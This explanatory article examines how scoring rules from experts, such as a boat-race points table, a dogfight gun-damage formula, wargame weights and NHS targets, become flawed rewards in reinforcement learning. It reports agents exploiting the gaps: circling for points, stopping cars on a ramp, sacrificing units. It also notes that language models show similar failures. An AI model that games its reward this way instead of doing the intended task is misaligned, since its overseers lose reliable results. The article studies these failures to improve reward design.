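# Scoring rules written by domain experts as a source of flawed rewards in reinforcement learning

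## How an expert's scoring rule becomes an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a flight simulator or a model of a patient. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, lists Go, the control of plasma in fusion reactors and the coding skills of language models among the achievements that reinforcement learning has contributed to.

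In chess, developers can reward an agent for winning. Most practical tasks have no such clear measure of success, so developers often turn to people who know the field, such as pilots, military officers, physicians or transport planners. These experts may already have a scoring rule, or they can write one. Their rules contain real knowledge, but in a number of documented cases they have also rewarded agents for behaviour that the experts did not want.

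### Policy, reward and total

An agent's policy is its learned way of choosing actions. The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number at each step. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, say one race or one simulated day, after which the agent gets no more reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Usually a later reward counts for a little less than an early one, because a discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies it once for every step of delay:

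total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.99, an income of one point per step that never stops adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points.

A reward measures how well the agent did without showing what it should have done, so the agent has to learn by trial and error. At first it acts more or less at random. Over thousands or millions of episodes, training makes the actions that led to high total reward more probable. Training uses only these totals and not the purpose of the reward function, so it favors a policy that merely scores well over one that does the job whenever the first has a higher total.

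"Scoring rule" here means any points table, metric, index or checklist that turns behaviour or outcomes into a number. Statisticians use the phrase more narrowly, for formulas that grade probability forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a formula "proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. A points table for air combat or hospital care has no such guarantee.

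A domain expert is someone who works in the field where the agent acts, not a machine-learning researcher. Most experts' scores are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the real goal, as an ambulance's response time stands in for lives saved. Reward misspecification is a gap between what the reward function rewards and what its designers want. Reward hacking is behaviour that gains reward through such a gap while failing the intended task.

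### The boat race

The standard example comes from the video game CoastRunners, described first-hand in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people think the aim of the game is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the boat raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

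Their agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

An example with invented numbers shows why an agent would circle rather than finish. Suppose circling earns one point per step indefinitely and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Circling is then worth 100 points from any step onward. Crossing the finish line ends the episode, so the agent earns no more points, and training would favour finishing only if the bonus for it exceeded 100 points. A designer who assumes that racers want to finish might set the bonus at ten points or leave it out.

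The boat's behavior depended on the course as well as the points table. If the targets had stayed down once hit, or if the course had lacked a lagoon, the same table might well have produced a boat that raced. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a reward function apart from the environment in which it is used. This makes review harder for an expert who sees only the points table.

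### Where the rules come from

In CoastRunners, a researcher reused a scoring rule that somebody had written for people. Clinical indices and scores from military exercises can become an agent's reward in the same way. Much of their appeal is their track record, but that record only shows how people behave under them.

In other projects, experts write the rule specifically for the agent. Physicians, for instance, write rubrics (checklists of weighted criteria) for grading language models' answers. These experts know that their rule will score a program, but they may never have seen one being trained.

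In other cases, an engineer writes the rule on an expert's advice. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) describes this as the typical arrangement in real applications. The expert states preferences, constraints and desired outcomes, but usually lacks the training to define a reward function. The engineer then writes the function, usually without knowing the field. The result is an elicited specification, which is a reward function or set of requirements that comes from asking domain experts what counts as good.

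An elicited specification often takes the form of features and weights:

reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ measures one feature of an outcome, and each w sets how much that feature counts. For a policy on pandemic lockdowns, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) suggests measuring the share of people in a critical condition, the severity of the rules in force and hospital capacity. The weights are harder to choose, since few officials could say how many critical cases a week of closed schools is worth. All eight driving-research teams that described their methods for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had tuned their reward functions by trial and error. Describing the aim more fully in words may not help much. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a language model an extremely detailed description of the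 desired reward, the function it wrote was often no closer to that reward than one it wrote with no description. They did better by collecting preferences between pairs of imagined outcomes that differed in at most two features. However, a formula or another language model supplied those preferences, so the result is little evidence of how well a physician or an official would answer.

Expert advice also enters through reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards so that the agent learns faster. DeepMind (2020) warns that such rewards can change which policy is best, and gives the circling boat as an example. Researchers have known since 1999 that one form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s) for how promising it is, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. A boat then gains reward by approaching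 the finish and loses it by turning away, so a full circle earns it nothing, ignoring the discount γ. Points for hitting targets don't have this guarantee, and neither does most expert advice to give partial credit.

### The same rule for people and for agents

A rule with gaps can work for years among people because they fill the gaps. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to a contract. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover hurricanes or rotten peas, but law and custom supply the missing terms. An agent in training has only the written terms, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

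Fear and professional duty also affect how people respond to a scoring rule. One damage score in simulated dogfights rewarded flying head-on at another aircraft's guns, which a pilot has reason to fear. In a milder case, Meta's agent Diplodocus found a very risky opening for Germany in the board game Diplomacy. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player quoted by Dharna and colleagues, suspects that adopting it would improve his average. He still does not play it in full, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in. Training an agent to maximize its expected score does not account for such reluctance unless somebody writes it into the reward.

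An agent also tries far more strategies than a person does. A hospital manager might try a few ways of running a clinic in a year. A training run can try millions and keeps whatever scores well, so it repeatedly finds loopholes that a person would rarely come across. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested what happens as this search gets stronger by training agents of different sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards across four simulated tasks. In one task, cars merged onto a highway, and the reward was for high average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Smaller models merged with a little disruption, but larger ones stopped their car on the ramp permanently, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast and left the passenger stuck. A scoring rule that works with a weak agent may therefore fail with a stronger one, and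 in four of the nine cases the change was abrupt.

Language models are a partial exception to the contrast because they first learn from human writing and pick up human norms from it. Dharna and colleagues still find the same failures in them.

People game targets too, and the English health service is a well-studied case. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each health care organisation, based on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers whose organisations did badly risked dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects the evidence on what followed. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening calls within 8 minutes, and inspectors found that staff in a third of the services had "corrected" response times to below that limit. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until they were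 confident of seeing them within the four-hour target. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, which no target covered, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

The targets probably did good as well. Before the star ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40 percent of urgent calls in time. By the end of the first year in which the target counted towards the ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent. Official figures for March 2003 show that almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of waiting patients in Scotland and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real. Bevan (2009), in *Have targets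 done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, later argued that patients had gained. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, point out that the ambulance target existed across the United Kingdom but only England built it into a published ranking, so the pressure to meet the same target differed between countries.

In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations gamed their figures. The true share is unknown because nobody audited the data systematically, but the range is consistent with a large group of what they call "honest triers", people who share the aim of the target and do not fiddle the numbers even when they fall short. Training has no counterpart to this group, because if a trick earns more reward than honest work and the agent can find it, training pushes the agent towards the trick.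 A history of people gaming a score is therefore an easily obtained and fairly good guide to what an agent will do with it.

### Kinds of flaw

Nearly every scoring rule has some flaw when used as a reward. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in principle, some agent can raise its proxy score while doing worse at the true goal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) restates the result, with the only exceptions being trivial cases where one of the two rewards is constant. (A proxy that ranks all behaviour exactly as the true goal does is also safe, but it hardly counts as a proxy.) The theorem doesn't establish how much harm a gap between the proxy and the goal does, or whether an agent will find it during training. Both depend on the particular rule, and five faults are worth looking for.

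The simplest flaw in a scoring rule is a missing term. The eye clinic's target counted new patients but not returning ones, so the clinic improved its score in a way that harmed returning patients. A rule can also include the right term but measure it too narrowly. Pan and colleagues describe a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

A scoring rule may include all the right factors but give them the wrong weights. This seems to do less harm than measuring the wrong things, though the evidence is limited. Of the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues built, four were wrong only in their weights. In their summary, they report a drop in true performance for just one of these four, though a second did harm when training ran longer. The other five measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in too few places, and four of them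 did harm.

An agent can sometimes raise its score by changing the measured quantity without doing the job. The textbook example is a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dust and dumps it out to collect it again. The ambulance services that altered their recorded response times similarly improved their scores without reaching patients any faster.

Reward for ending early is easier to miss, because it depends on signs and totals more than on any single entry in the table. The arithmetic is the reverse of the boat's. If every step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, continuing forever gives a total of −100, so the agent does better by ending the episode in any way that loses fewer points, even a crash or a death. A clinical glucose risk score created this incentive when researchers used it to train insulin dosing.

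The last fault is in aggregation, the way separate scores combine into one reward. In a weighted sum, enough easy points can make up for a serious failure. Muslimani and colleagues use a toy driving task in which a safe trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so this reward ranks it above a car that stays parked. Driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six, which would probably surprise an expert who chose −50 as a severe penalty.

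Some researchers accept that written rewards will have such faults and change how the agent interprets them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the setting she had in mind. In the paper's example, the designer of a robot's reward thinks about grass and dirt paths but doesn't consider lava. The robot infers that she would have written the same reward whether or not she minded lava, so it treats lava's value as unknown and steers around it. The paper tests the method in small grid worlds. The method needs a model of the setting for which the designer wrote the reward. For a score that experts wrote for judging people, that setting includes those people's unwritten norms.

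## Air combat: a gun-damage score that paid for head-on attacks

Fighter pilots' training rules put in writing the kind of norms that many other professions leave unstated, such as how close two aircraft may pass and from which directions a pilot may simulate a gun attack. The AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest of simulated dogfights in 2019 and 2020, scored agents on gun damage without accounting for those rules. The winning agent flew straight at its opponents and sometimes passed within 100 feet of them.

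### The contest

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the trials to test whether programs could learn the basic manoeuvres of close-range air combat. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and a set of practice opponents, and its staff describe the trials in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). DARPA picked eight teams, including a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin, a large defence company. The teams' agents fought the laboratory's agents in November 2019 and January 2020, and from May 2020 they also fought each other.

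Colonel Dan Javorsek, the DARPA programme manager and a former F-16 pilot, recalled in Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* that many of the agents in the first trial flew into the ground or flew off without engaging the opponent. By the second trial, their flying looked like dogfighting.

Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the final in August 2020, beating Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then won 5 to 0 against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks. Most of the fights with Banger ended at the merge, when two approaching aircraft pass each other, and he survived the early merges only in the fifth. The Center for Public Integrity reported that he never fired a shot and that Heron's agent scored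 213 kills for 16 losses against other programs.

### The damage score

The simulated gun fired no bullets. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, describes it as essentially a laser beam. An aircraft did damage for as long as its opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose. Lockheed Martin's team published the exact rule in Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. The cone was 2 degrees wide and ran from 500 to 3,000 feet. For an opponent inside it at a distance of d feet,

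damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

and outside it the damage was zero. The rate therefore rose from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero, which happened through gun damage or by dropping below an altitude of 1,000 feet. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

Neither paper names the person who chose the damage formula, but people who knew air combat were involved in the project. DeMay had served for more than 21 years as a naval aviator, and current and former pilots helped the laboratory design the display for the human contestant.

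The formula depends on distance and aim. It has no term for the direction of the attack, so a shot from in front earns as much as one from behind. It also has no term for the risk of a collision or for debris from an aircraft that blows up ahead. Pope and colleagues don't list collision among the ways to lose. The simulator rewarded each agent only for the damage it dealt and deducted nothing for the damage it took, although an agent that lost all its health could earn nothing more.

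Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, closing at v feet per second, and one of them holds perfect aim from 3,000 feet down to 500. Its opponent is in range for 2500/v seconds. The distance shrinks steadily, so the average damage rate is halfway between 0 and 1:

damage in one pass = ½ × 2500/v = 1250/v

At a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, the head-on pass takes 1.7 seconds and deals about 0.83 damage, compared with 2.1 seconds and about 1.04 damage at 1,200 feet per second. The faster speed is realistic, since Pressman reports aircraft speeds above 500 miles per hour, and two aircraft flying at 500 miles per hour close at about 1,470 feet per second.

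If full health is 1, a single head-on pass can destroy an aircraft or nearly destroy it. Pope and colleagues never state the starting health. A value near 1 fits their description of the final, in which most fights ended in the first nose-to-nose exchange and left the winner with little health. It fits less well with their remark that some training fights ended one step after the first hit, because a step lasts a fiftieth of a second and the formula allows at most 0.02 damage in that time.

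Much of the damage comes at the very end of the pass. The table shows the total damage dealt by an attacker with perfect aim who breaks off at various distances.

| Attacker breaks off at | Damage, closing at 1,500 ft/s | Damage, closing at 1,200 ft/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 ft | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 800 ft | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 500 ft | 0.83 | 1.04 |

At the higher speed, the last 300 feet before the 500-foot mark take a fifth of a second and account for more than a fifth of the damage. Inside 500 feet, the attacker neither gains nor loses points. It has a third of a second to avoid a collision, and its score is the same whether it misses by 400 feet or 40.

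In a head-on pass each aircraft is in the other's sights, so the formula favours whichever one aims better. The simulator helped the agents aim by giving them the exact position and speed of both aircraft and letting them adjust the controls 50 times a second. Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator on the trials, credited Heron's agent with "superhuman aiming ability" in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). With noisy sensors or a gun that scattered its fire, a head-on pass might not have been worth the risk under the same formula.

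### What pilots may do in training

The U.S. Air Force (2020) training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart during air-to-air manoeuvres, and farther at night or in bad weather. Inside 9,000 feet, an attacker must also stop any gun attack from within 45 degrees of the target's nose (more than 135 degrees of aspect, the angle measured from the tail). The simulator's gun reached only 3,000 feet, so every head-on shot it rewarded would have broken this rule.

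The Center for Public Integrity reports that Heron's agent turned towards its enemy at once, fired as it closed in, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots who watched noted that such passes would violate training regulations, according to Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*.

Banger began the match by following these rules, which pilots build their habits on, even though he was in no physical danger sitting on the ground in a virtual-reality headset. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the agent's freedom from the rules helped it gain an advantage. Banger changed his approach as the match went on and lasted longer in each round. The 5 to 0 result therefore partly reflects the different rules he and the agent were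 trained under, and it's hard to know how a pilot would have done after a few weeks of practice under the simulator's rules.

### Lockheed Martin's reward terms

An agent that can barely fly will almost never get an opponent into a 2-degree cone, so at first it would learn very little from damage alone. Lockheed Martin's team addressed this with reward-shaping terms that drew on fighter pilots' knowledge. They trained three policies and then a selector that chose among them ten times a second.

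The first policy sought what pilots call the control zone, an area behind an aircraft where a pursuer keeps the advantage whatever the other pilot does. It is roughly a cone that spreads from the tail, 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees at 4,000. The main term for reaching it uses two angles. The track angle θ measures how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent. The adverse angle φ measures how far the agent is from the opponent's tail, from 0 directly behind to 180 degrees directly in front. With both angles divided by 180, the term is

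(θ − 2) × S(φ) − θ + 1

where S is a smooth switch, close to 0 when the agent is behind the opponent and close to 1 when it is in front. From behind, the term comes to 1 − θ, so perfect aim earns 1. From in front it comes to −1 wherever the nose points. A perfectly aimed head-on approach thus cost the agent a point at every step, while the same aim from behind gained it one. The policy learned to go for the tail.

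The other two policies, which the team called shooters, had no such term but instead had a penalty of −θ^(4/9), which depends only on the agent's own aim and is zero for perfect aim from any side. The rest of their reward came from getting the opponent in their sights, staying out of the opponent's, and not flying too low. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, because nothing in their reward depended on the adverse angle. The team calls this change in the reward the most important difference between the policies. The shooters also started their training fights with one aircraft already in the other's sights, whereas half of the control-zone policy's fights started from random positions.

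Discounting also favoured a quick shot over patient manoeuvring. The team used a discount factor of 0.99, and the three policies acted 50 times a second, so a reward ten seconds away counted for less than 1 percent of an immediate one. Getting behind an opponent can easily take that long, so training does little to encourage it unless the designers reward progress towards the opponent's tail, as they did for the control-zone policy.

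In the first six versions of the agent, the reward reflected the pilots' preference for the tail by penalizing the selector for being anywhere other than directly behind the opponent. In the seventh version, the team replaced that penalty with one for poor aim, and they kept the new reward for the version they entered in the final. Pope and colleagues wanted the selector's strategies to be "well aligned with the scoring metric of the environment". Results against test opponents improved, but the seventh version's selector also had a third policy to choose from, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new reward alone.

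In the final, Lockheed Martin's agent was usually shot down in the first nose-to-nose exchange. It got in 7 percent more shots than Heron's agent, but from farther away, so each did less damage on average. Inside 800 feet it tended to stop attacking and set up for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect that this habit came from giving both aircraft ten times the normal health in training, which made surviving for a second pass look more valuable than it was.

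Another possible cause lies in their published formulas, where the reward for having the opponent in one's sights fades at close range. It falls to half strength at 1,000 feet and about 2 percent at 800, while the penalty for being in the opponent's sights stays close to full strength until almost 400 feet. These terms gave an agent an incentive to turn away just where the simulator's damage rate was approaching its maximum. Lockheed Martin's reward was therefore misspecified for winning the contest, though it was probably the better of the two for training an agent to fly as a pilot would. Pope and colleagues suggest that their agent would suit missions "where self-preservation is paramount".

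### Playbacks and a warning about shaping

A former pilot and an Air Force officer checked the policies trained by Lockheed Martin's team by watching a few playbacks of simulated fights and judging the behaviour by eye. The team reshaped the rewards interactively into their final form. Heron Systems also reviewed flights after the event. Its vice president of research told Janes, for *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*, that the company analysed its agent's flight patterns with a tool called TacView.

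Few pilots could tell from the expression (θ − 2) × S(φ) − θ + 1 how an aircraft would fly, but any of them can recognise a head-on gun attack in a playback. Pope and colleagues don't record what their two reviewers objected to, so it's hard to tell how much the review achieved. The second version of the control-zone policy added a penalty for getting too close. This sounds like something a pilot would request, but Pope and colleagues don't explain where it came from. The penalty applied only to an agent chasing from behind, where the danger is overshooting the target.

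Both head-on shooters flew in the final, so the reviewers evidently didn't get them removed. That wasn't necessarily a failure of review, because the team wanted to win and these policies were useful under the contest's score. To catch the flaw, a reviewer would have had to object to that score, which Lockheed Martin did not control.

DeMay and colleagues also warn that shaping, which builds expert knowledge into the reward, is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". They add that it stops the agent from finding the best strategy, because the developer has already prescribed part of the solution. They preferred to start with easy tasks and gradually make them harder, which can remove the need for shaping. Their most advanced agents trained by playing against earlier copies of themselves.

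This advice is reasonable if the underlying score is right, but the simulator's score rewarded head-on attacks. Lockheed Martin's shaping steered one of its policies away from them. An agent trained only on the damage score, with no advice from pilots, would have had even less reason to avoid them.

### A flaw in the score or a sound tactic?

Heron's agent may have done nothing wrong. Air forces write training rules so that pilots survive training, and an enemy won't follow them. The U.S. Navy's training manual *Air Combat Maneuvering* prohibits head-on gun attacks and tells students to keep a 500-foot bubble around their aircraft. But it describes the bubble as a training rule and warns that keeping it in real combat could put a pilot directly into the path of an enemy's forward-firing weapons. So Heron's agent broke at least one rule that the Navy expects pilots to reconsider in war.

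The case is stronger for uncrewed aircraft. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology at the think tank New America, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI pilots could be useful in sacrificial aircraft that absorb enemy fire. A commander might accept a risky exchange for a cheap drone but not for a crewed F-16. The damage score had no term for the value of the attacker's own aircraft, which could be close to right for some drones.

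Still, the 500-foot distance also has a purpose in combat. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range risks flying into the wreckage and sucking metal into the engine. A drone has the same problem. Heron's agent never had to deal with debris or with uncertainty about where its opponent was. Banger told reporters that technology can outpace people "in a precise, pristine environment", according to Popular Science.

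Javorsek was also cautious about the result. Verdict quotes him as saying after the event that the outcome did not rule out that the AI was "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered. He added that the fights had included some peculiar behaviour. He told Pressman that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. Neither remark singles out the damage formula, so they are better evidence of a general worry about the simulator than of a specific flaw in it.

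Researchers could settle much of the argument by adding debris, collisions, sensor noise and a realistic gun to the simulator, retraining the agents and checking whether they still attack head-on. If they do, pilots might learn something from the tactic. The published accounts of the trials don't include such a test, so the tactic remains unproven.

Even if head-on attacks are a sound tactic, rewarding them was a problem because DARPA wanted to learn whether agents could master basic fighter manoeuvres. A fight that ends in the first two seconds contains hardly any. In the final, Lockheed Martin's agent generally gained and kept the better position when it survived the first exchange, but it seldom did. DeMay and colleagues say most teams produced agents capable of varied attacking and defensive manoeuvres, so the trials answered DARPA's question, but the score didn't favour the agent that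 manoeuvred best. A rule that gave no points for head-on shots, as in training, would have tested those skills more directly.

Weaker agents probably wouldn't have revealed the flaw in the gun-damage score. An agent that flies into the ground can't hold a 2-degree aim on an aircraft approaching head-on at 1,500 feet per second, so a review after the first trial would have found little besides crashes. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that only their larger driving models discovered the trick of parking on the ramp.

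### Training rules in real flights

The trials were a preliminary to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which moved from simulation to real aircraft, where a near miss at 100 feet endangers people. ACE used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that agents can fly with human pilots on board to take over if necessary. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first in-air dogfight tests between an AI-controlled F-16 and one flown by a human pilot, held in 2023.

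The training manual that the U.S. Air Force (2022) issued in November of that year, just before the flights began, has the same 500-foot minimum and the same limit on gun attacks from the front. This time the programme treated the rules as requirements for the agents. In an update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, the Defense Department claimed that the team had devised new ways to train agents to meet safety requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and to check whether they did. The update lists combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire as ethical requirements.

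The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, while the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to its flight-critical software. The dogfights started with defensive set-ups, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements. In the nose-to-nose engagements, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen of the Air Force Test Pilot School. The human pilots on board never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

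Assuming a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour (1,760 feet per second), an attacker that broke off at 2,000 feet would have earned only about 0.11 damage under the AlphaDogfight formula, while one that held its aim until 500 feet would have earned 0.71. An agent trained on the old score alone would thus have had a strong incentive to keep flying at its opponent, and the ACE team had to remove that incentive or stop the agent from acting on it.

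DefenseScoop doesn't report whether the team put penalties for breaking the rules into the reward or left the reward alone and overrode dangerous commands in flight. The difference matters because an agent held back only by an outside limit may still press against it whenever it can. The department also did not disclose who won the dogfights, so outsiders can't tell how much the training rules reduced the agent's performance. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall had said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he was speaking generally about DARPA's comparisons of crewed and uncrewed combat.

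## Military wargames: points for losses and objectives

The designers of a dogfight can score it on damage alone. Ground forces also fight for towns and river crossings, so a wargame, a simulated battle that militaries use for training and planning, usually awards points for ground as well as for losses. A typical score for one side is

score = a × enemy strength destroyed − b × own strength lost + c × turns holding the objective

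The game ends after a fixed number of turns, so a side that reaches the objective late earns fewer points. To turn the score into a reward, researchers can give the agent the change in its score after each turn. These changes add up to the final score, so without discounting, the agent that earns the most reward also has the highest score.

The weights a, b and c set how many losses an objective is worth. Officers make that judgement in any plan, but rarely have to express it as a number.

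### A perfect attack worth nothing

Cannon and Goericke, a US Marine Corps captain and a German Army major, had trouble with these weights at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. For *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they trained agents in Atlatl, a simple wargame that the school built for AI research. Units move and fire in turns on a map of hexagons. The agent commands the blue side, and a script usually commands the red side.

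Each unit normally starts with 100 points of strength. In open ground, a full-strength infantry unit takes 50 points from another with each attack, and a half-strength unit takes 25. Once a unit falls below 50, the game removes it and counts all its strength as lost. Blue's score rose by 1 for each point of strength that red lost and fell by 2 for each point that blue lost. In one passage, Cannon and Goericke explain the double penalty as a way to represent the defender's advantage, but they write in their conclusions that these values "were introduced arbitrarily".

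In their simplest scenario, two blue infantry units face one red unit that stays put and shoots at anyone next to it. Blue's best plan is to bring both units alongside in the same turn. Red shoots first and takes 50 points from one of them. The two blue units then take 75 from red, and the game removes it:

score = 1 × 100 − 2 × 50 = 0

A perfect attack therefore scores the same as staying away. With discounting, the attack scores slightly worse because the loss comes before the gain. A blue unit that attacks alone loses all its strength after taking only 25 points from red, for a score of 25 − 200 = −175. Agents often attack like this early in training. In one version of the scenario, three of five agents averaged exactly −175 after 100,000 training steps, even though Cannon and Goericke had by then changed the reward to encourage attacks.

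Under the original reward, agents learned to avoid red altogether. Cannon and Goericke had worked out the best play for the small scenarios by hand, so an agent that refuses to attack is easy to recognise. If the reward had penalised losses on both sides equally, the perfect attack would have earned 50 points, though a lone attack would still have lost 75.

### What the repaired reward paid for

Cannon and Goericke left Atlatl's score alone and changed the reward. They ignored every turn in which blue's score fell, and multiplied the gains from the other turns by the share of blue units still alive:

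reward = max(0, score for the turn) × blue units alive / blue units at the start

(In the simplest scenario they used the share of strength left instead.) Agents now earned reward for attacking but not for avoidance. In a battle of two units against two, all five agents learned the best plan, which was to attack the red units one at a time with both blue units.

A drawback of the repair was that damage no longer reduced the reward directly unless it destroyed a unit. This affected the agents' choices when Cannon and Goericke added a city worth 20 points for each turn that a blue unit occupied it, in a 20-turn game. If red's first shot hits the blue unit nearer the city, that unit can stay to help destroy red, or leave for the city at once and let its partner fight alone. The table compares the two choices under the game's rules.

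| | Both units fight, then one takes the city | The damaged unit leaves at once |
|---|---|---|
| Red strength destroyed | 100 | 100 |
| Blue strength lost | 50 | 75 |
| Turns in the city | 6 | 8 |
| Atlatl score | 120 | 110 |
| Repaired reward | 220 | 260 |

Staying gives a higher score, but leaving gives a higher reward, and the three agents that mastered this scenario left. Cannon and Goericke call this the optimal behaviour, while acknowledging that it weakens blue and lowers the score. Many commanders might also choose to leave, since two more turns in the city could well be worth 25 points of strength. Without the double penalty, which Cannon and Goericke describe as arbitrary, losses on both sides would count equally and leaving would also give the higher score, by 185 to 170.

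The repaired reward could also rank results in the wrong order. In the two-against-two battle, perfect play left blue with either 75 points of strength and a reward of 150, or 50 points of strength and a reward of 175. The result with heavier losses earned the higher reward because blue lost its unit later, after more of its gains had counted in full. Red's random choice of target determined which result occurred, so the agents couldn't exploit this flaw, but they might have been able to in a larger battle.

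### The price of a city

Cannon and Goericke also varied the value of the city. When it was worth nothing, the agents destroyed the red unit and then stayed where they were. When it was worth 60 points a turn, both blue units went around the red unit and reached the city on turn 11. They collected points for each of the ten remaining turns and left the red unit at full strength.

Bypassing an enemy can be sound tactics, and it was especially safe here because the red unit never moved, so it could not retake the city or attack from behind. An agent that learned this habit against a scripted opponent might do badly against one that counter-attacks, and an officer could not see that risk from the points table.

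At 20 points, two of the five agents also went straight to the city, even though the reward favoured fighting first. They earned about 180 points of reward, while the agents that fought first averaged about 240. The two had settled on a simpler plan early in training and never found the better one. In a playback, their behaviour would look much like the bypass at 60 points, so a reviewer has to work out what the better plan would have earned to tell a flaw in the reward from a failure of training.

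The school has since changed the score. *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (Black and Darken, 2024) describes a version in which losses count equally for both sides and controlling a city earns 24 points per phase of the game, so five phases of control are worth more than destroying a full-strength unit. A side keeps control of a city after its unit leaves, until an enemy unit enters. A related paper, *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024), explains that urban areas serve as "a surrogate for all seize and hold operations". The newer rule rewards seizing more than holding, since an agent can drive through an undefended city and keep collecting points for it. Black is a Marine lieutenant colonel with combat experience, so a lack of military expertise doesn't fully explain the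 problem.

### Avoidance and sacrifice in Army simulations

The US Army Research Laboratory trained agents on Tiger Claw, a scenario from an Army course for captains in which a brigade attacks across a dry river bed. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions. The first ran in a modified copy of the video game StarCraft II. Blue earned 10 points for crossing the river bed and lost 10 for going back, and each unit destroyed was worth 10 points to the other side. The penalty for going back was sensible because without it a unit could have earned points indefinitely by driving back and forth, much as the boat in CoastRunners did by circling. But a unit that crossed, destroyed one enemy and was then lost still earned a net 10 points.

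Goecks and colleagues warn that trained policies will sacrifice units for a higher final reward, which a human commander might not accept. They added penalties for losses but found them hard to balance against the other goals. The agent wastes units if the penalty is too small and won't fight if it is too large.

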